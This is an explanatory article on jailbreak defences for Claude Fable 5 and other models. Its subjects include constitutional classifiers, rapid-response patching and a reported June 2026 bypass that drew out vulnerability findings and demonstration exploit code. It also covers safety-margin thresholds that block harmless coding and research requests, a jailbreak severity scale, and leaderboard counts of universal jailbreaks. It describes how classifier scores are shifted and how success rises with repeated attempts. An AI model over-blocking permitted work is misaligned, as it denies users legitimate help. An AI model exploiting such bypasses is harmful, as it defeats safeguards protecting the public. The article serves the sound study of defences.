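Since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic has used safety classifiers on its most capable models in addition to refusal training. In June 2026, a bypass of these safeguards led the US government to restrict the newly released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic responded by training a classifier against the reported technique.

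### Classifiers trained from a constitution

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic started from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A recipe for mustard is permitted, for example, and a recipe for mustard gas is not. Training works as follows:

1. A language model writes many requests and answers for each entry on the list, both permitted and forbidden.
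2. The developers have these examples translated into other languages and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. One classifier learns to label requests, and a second learns to label answers.
4. When the system is in use, the second classifier estimates after every token whether the answer will turn out to be harmful, and stops it if the estimate passes a threshold.

Each example gets its label from the list, so nobody has to score how harmful an answer is. When a new danger appears, the developers add it to the list and generate more examples. Because the check continues through the whole answer, it doesn't depend on the first few words as a shallow refusal does.

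On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, the classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7%. The training data was also synthetic, so human attackers were a harder test.

Earlier, 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype. Success required a single technique that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reports that most participants exploited the rubric used to grade the answers rather than purely trying to get past the defences. The grader seems to have been easier to exploit than the classifiers, which is a bad sign for training on such a grader's scores.

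The prototype blocked too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a more usable version to the public in an eight-level challenge. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) made three changes. The classifier now reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A lightweight check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to a more thorough one. The system also uses linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the model's hidden states and can detect signs of harmful content that often appear there even when the model doesn't refuse.

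The two-stage check saves a lot of computation. If the light first check uses 1 unit of computation per conversation, the thorough second check uses 50, and 2% of conversations go on to the second stage, the average is 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2 units instead of 50. The first check can also be oversensitive, because a false alarm only triggers the second check. Cunningham and colleagues reported that the full system used one-fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that reads whole conversations, and that it refused 0.05% of real traffic.

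### Learning from one example

No classifier stops every attack, so developers also need to know how much they can learn from an attack that succeeds. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response*. They took a few examples of each jailbreaking strategy and had a language model write many similar ones. The best of their five methods trained a classifier on these examples to block such requests.

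Given one example of each strategy, this classifier cut the success rate of further jailbreaks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and of variants that differed from the examples by a factor of more than 15. An attack that used to work 36% of the time would then work less than 0.15% of the time in the first case and less than 2.4% in the second.

A patch can therefore protect against close variants of an attack, though less well than against the attack itself. The additional examples seem essential, since the results depended on their number and on the capability of the model that wrote them. Wittel and Wu had added only the original spam message to their filter's training data, and most padded copies still got through. But every variant in *Rapid Response* was related to a strategy the classifier had seen, so the study doesn't show how the classifier would handle an unrelated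 attack.

### The Amazon report

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. The government learned of their report and on June 12 imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

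Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the behaviour in the report. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the following day. According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and any information the model gives in the remaining cases is too vague to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8.

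The 99% is a score on a known attack. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts behind it, or a figure for variants of the technique or for unrelated ones. *Rapid Response* makes it plausible that the classifier also stops close variants, but Anthropic has not published a test of this. Repeated attempts with the reported technique could also still succeed. If 1% of attempts got through and each were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

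Anthropic also says that, with the fix, the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it doesn't say how much more often.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". The security newsletter Resilient Cyber took this to mean that CAISI had verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic didn't say that in its announcement.

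### Whether the bypass was dangerous

Anthropic's main argument is that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

A second post by Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, which serve the classifiers much as the constitution served the earlier ones.

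| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | blocked |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits | blocked |
| Low-risk dual use | finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | many allowed, a large fraction blocked |
| Benign use | debugging, installing security updates | allowed, apart from false positives |

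Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained belongs in the third row. The demonstration code is harder to place, because the second row includes writing exploits, even easy ones. Anthropic's evidence that other models could do the same makes this example less worrying, but it doesn't show that the technique would have failed on a harder example.

Some critics thought the government had overreacted and that blocking the behaviour would do harm. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted an assessment that the prompts had worked "because they were defensive requests". On this view, removing the ability would also make a model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. Willison worried that officials without technical knowledge would ban any model that can help people secure their code.

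Users had complained about the filters even before the fix. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described them as almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that when its author asked Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks, the classifier blocked the request and passed it to Opus 4.8.

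### The safety margin

Many of these false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who shifts a classifier's output a little still can't get a dangerous request through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier scores how dangerous a request looks, from 0 to 1, and a jailbreak lowers each score by up to 0.3. The table compares the results for a lenient threshold of 0.7 and a strict one of 0.2.

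| Request | Normal score | Score with jailbreak | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a new exploit | 0.9 | 0.6 | jailbreak works | blocked either way |
| Find a known type of vulnerability | 0.4 | 0.1 | always allowed | jailbreak works |
| Fix a simple bug | 0.1 | 0 | always allowed | always allowed |

With the strict threshold, the jailbreak still works, but only on a request that the lenient threshold would have allowed anyway. Anthropic says that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by June 30 were of this minor kind. However, the strict threshold also blocks other users' vulnerability searches. Lowd and Meek found the same trade-off in spam filters, which became easier to fool when they allowed fewer false positives.

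The margin helps only if a jailbreak shifts the scores by a limited amount. A technique that lowered them by 0.8 would get the exploit past both thresholds, and no threshold that allows ordinary bug fixes could stop it. This is why Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which unblock a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic thinks making any model fully immune to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and it combines the classifiers with refusal training, access controls and later review of suspicious use.

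### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

The June dispute was hard to settle partly because companies and governments had no shared way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic therefore drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
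- **Breadth:** how many different targets or attack tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum maps to one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the sum understates the danger, but can't lower it. According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many attack tasks would rate CJS-4, while one that produces a textbook example of a database attack would rate CJS-0.

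Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, publicly disclosed in December 2021. The example compares a jailbroken model finding the flaw in December 2021 with one finding it today. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it in 2021, whereas every scanner detects it now. The axis scores below are made up to show how the calculation works.

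| Axis | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth (one vulnerability only) | 0 | not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | not scored |
| Discoverability | 1 | not scored |
| Result | total of 8 | CJS-0 |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops, regardless of the other axes. The model does the same thing in both columns, and only the alternatives have changed. In 2021, reviewers could also have raised the level, because Anthropic lists a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software as one reason to do so.

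Unlike the CJS scale, JADES and LEAK do not compare a response with what is already available, so a component that anyone can find with a search engine counts as much as a secret one of equal weight. Using the CJS scale would steer a developer away from suppressing publicly available components. But the scale also rates a jailbreak of one model as less severe whenever a weaker or less protected model offers the same help, even if this gives every developer a reason to leave the problem to the others.

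The breadth axis also changes which techniques a developer would address first. Suppose technique X extracts all four components of one harmful goal and nothing else, while technique Y extracts half of the weighted components of each of 40 goals. A single answer gets a component score of 1.0 with X and 0.5 with Y, so a developer who fixes the worst leaks first would start with X. Y ranks higher on the breadth axis. Y would also have the higher average component score across all 40 goals, 0.5 compared with 0.025 for X, but the developer would have to try each technique on every goal to find this out. Anthropic adds that when an attack needs several steps, a broad technique is more likely to cover them all.

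Developers can use a high breadth score to decide which technique to fix first. The fix won't necessarily be as broad as the technique, since they could still train a classifier that recognizes only the wording in the report.

Resilient Cyber considers the four axes a solid foundation but expects the scale to repeat some problems of CVSS, the system security teams use to score software flaws from 0 to 10. It cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random. CVSS scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the flaw exposes. Similarly, a jailbreak matters far more if the model controls live infrastructure than if it answers customers' questions.

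The newsletter also questions whether companies should own a scale that rates their own products. The Amazon bypass is a good example, because Anthropic both wrote the scale and ran the comparison with other models. If those models could do everything Fable 5 did, the scale would put its capability gain close to zero. That rating may well be correct, but it would also support Anthropic's position in the dispute.

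In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four axes.

Anthropic also invited outside researchers to report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls this programme much more transparent than usual, because participants don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may tell other affected companies. But the programme doesn't pay participants or cover areas such as biological weapons.

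### Fable 5 and its rivals on the same attacks

The best public comparison is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization FAR.AI. It tested models from four companies on 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from public sources, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker.

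They rewrote the public techniques because companies patch the exact prompts that circulate widely. This makes the test harder than a replay of old attacks, though the underlying ideas were already known.

The scoring included a fine-grained harm metric. For each request, a rubric listed the harmful information that a full answer would contain, following Sharma and colleagues' method. An answer succeeded only if it contained at least half of this information and scored at least 0.75 for both compliance and relevance. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area.

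| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, after the fix, and found no universal jailbreaks. The result shows that its safeguards as a whole resist a wide range of known techniques, but not what the new classifier contributed. They also found no universal jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so the test can't distinguish between the stronger models. They attribute the best results to more than a year of work on several layers of defence, but they didn't test the layers separately.

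Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random trials also doesn't rule them out. The true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 universal jailbreaks in a space of 100 million combinations. The automated judges also missed 23.6% of the successful answers that people identified. If they missed answers at that rate for every technique, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of the requests for its measured success rate to reach the 75% threshold.

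The expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. For chemistry, explosives, nuclear threats and hacking, Grok 4.5 had about as many in each area as Grok 4.3, or more. Whatever SpaceXAI, the developer, did about biology did not carry over to those areas.

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which they expect to work better on the strongest models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) included some. The study used 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judges from different companies agreed. Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1 resisted most attacks. Attacks seeking exploit development or ransomware had near-zero success rates against both models but succeeded more often against Opus 4.8.

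The Fable models did worse on subjects outside the cybersecurity classifiers' list. Fable 5 was the weakest of the three on misinformation, and attacks that sought psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1. We would expect this if the classifiers protect little beyond the listed subjects, though differences in the models' own training could also explain some of it.

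In August 2026, Anthropic loosened one of the classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that far fewer harmless biology questions now trigger it than at launch. The classifier still blocks clearly harmful and dual-use content, as well as some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.
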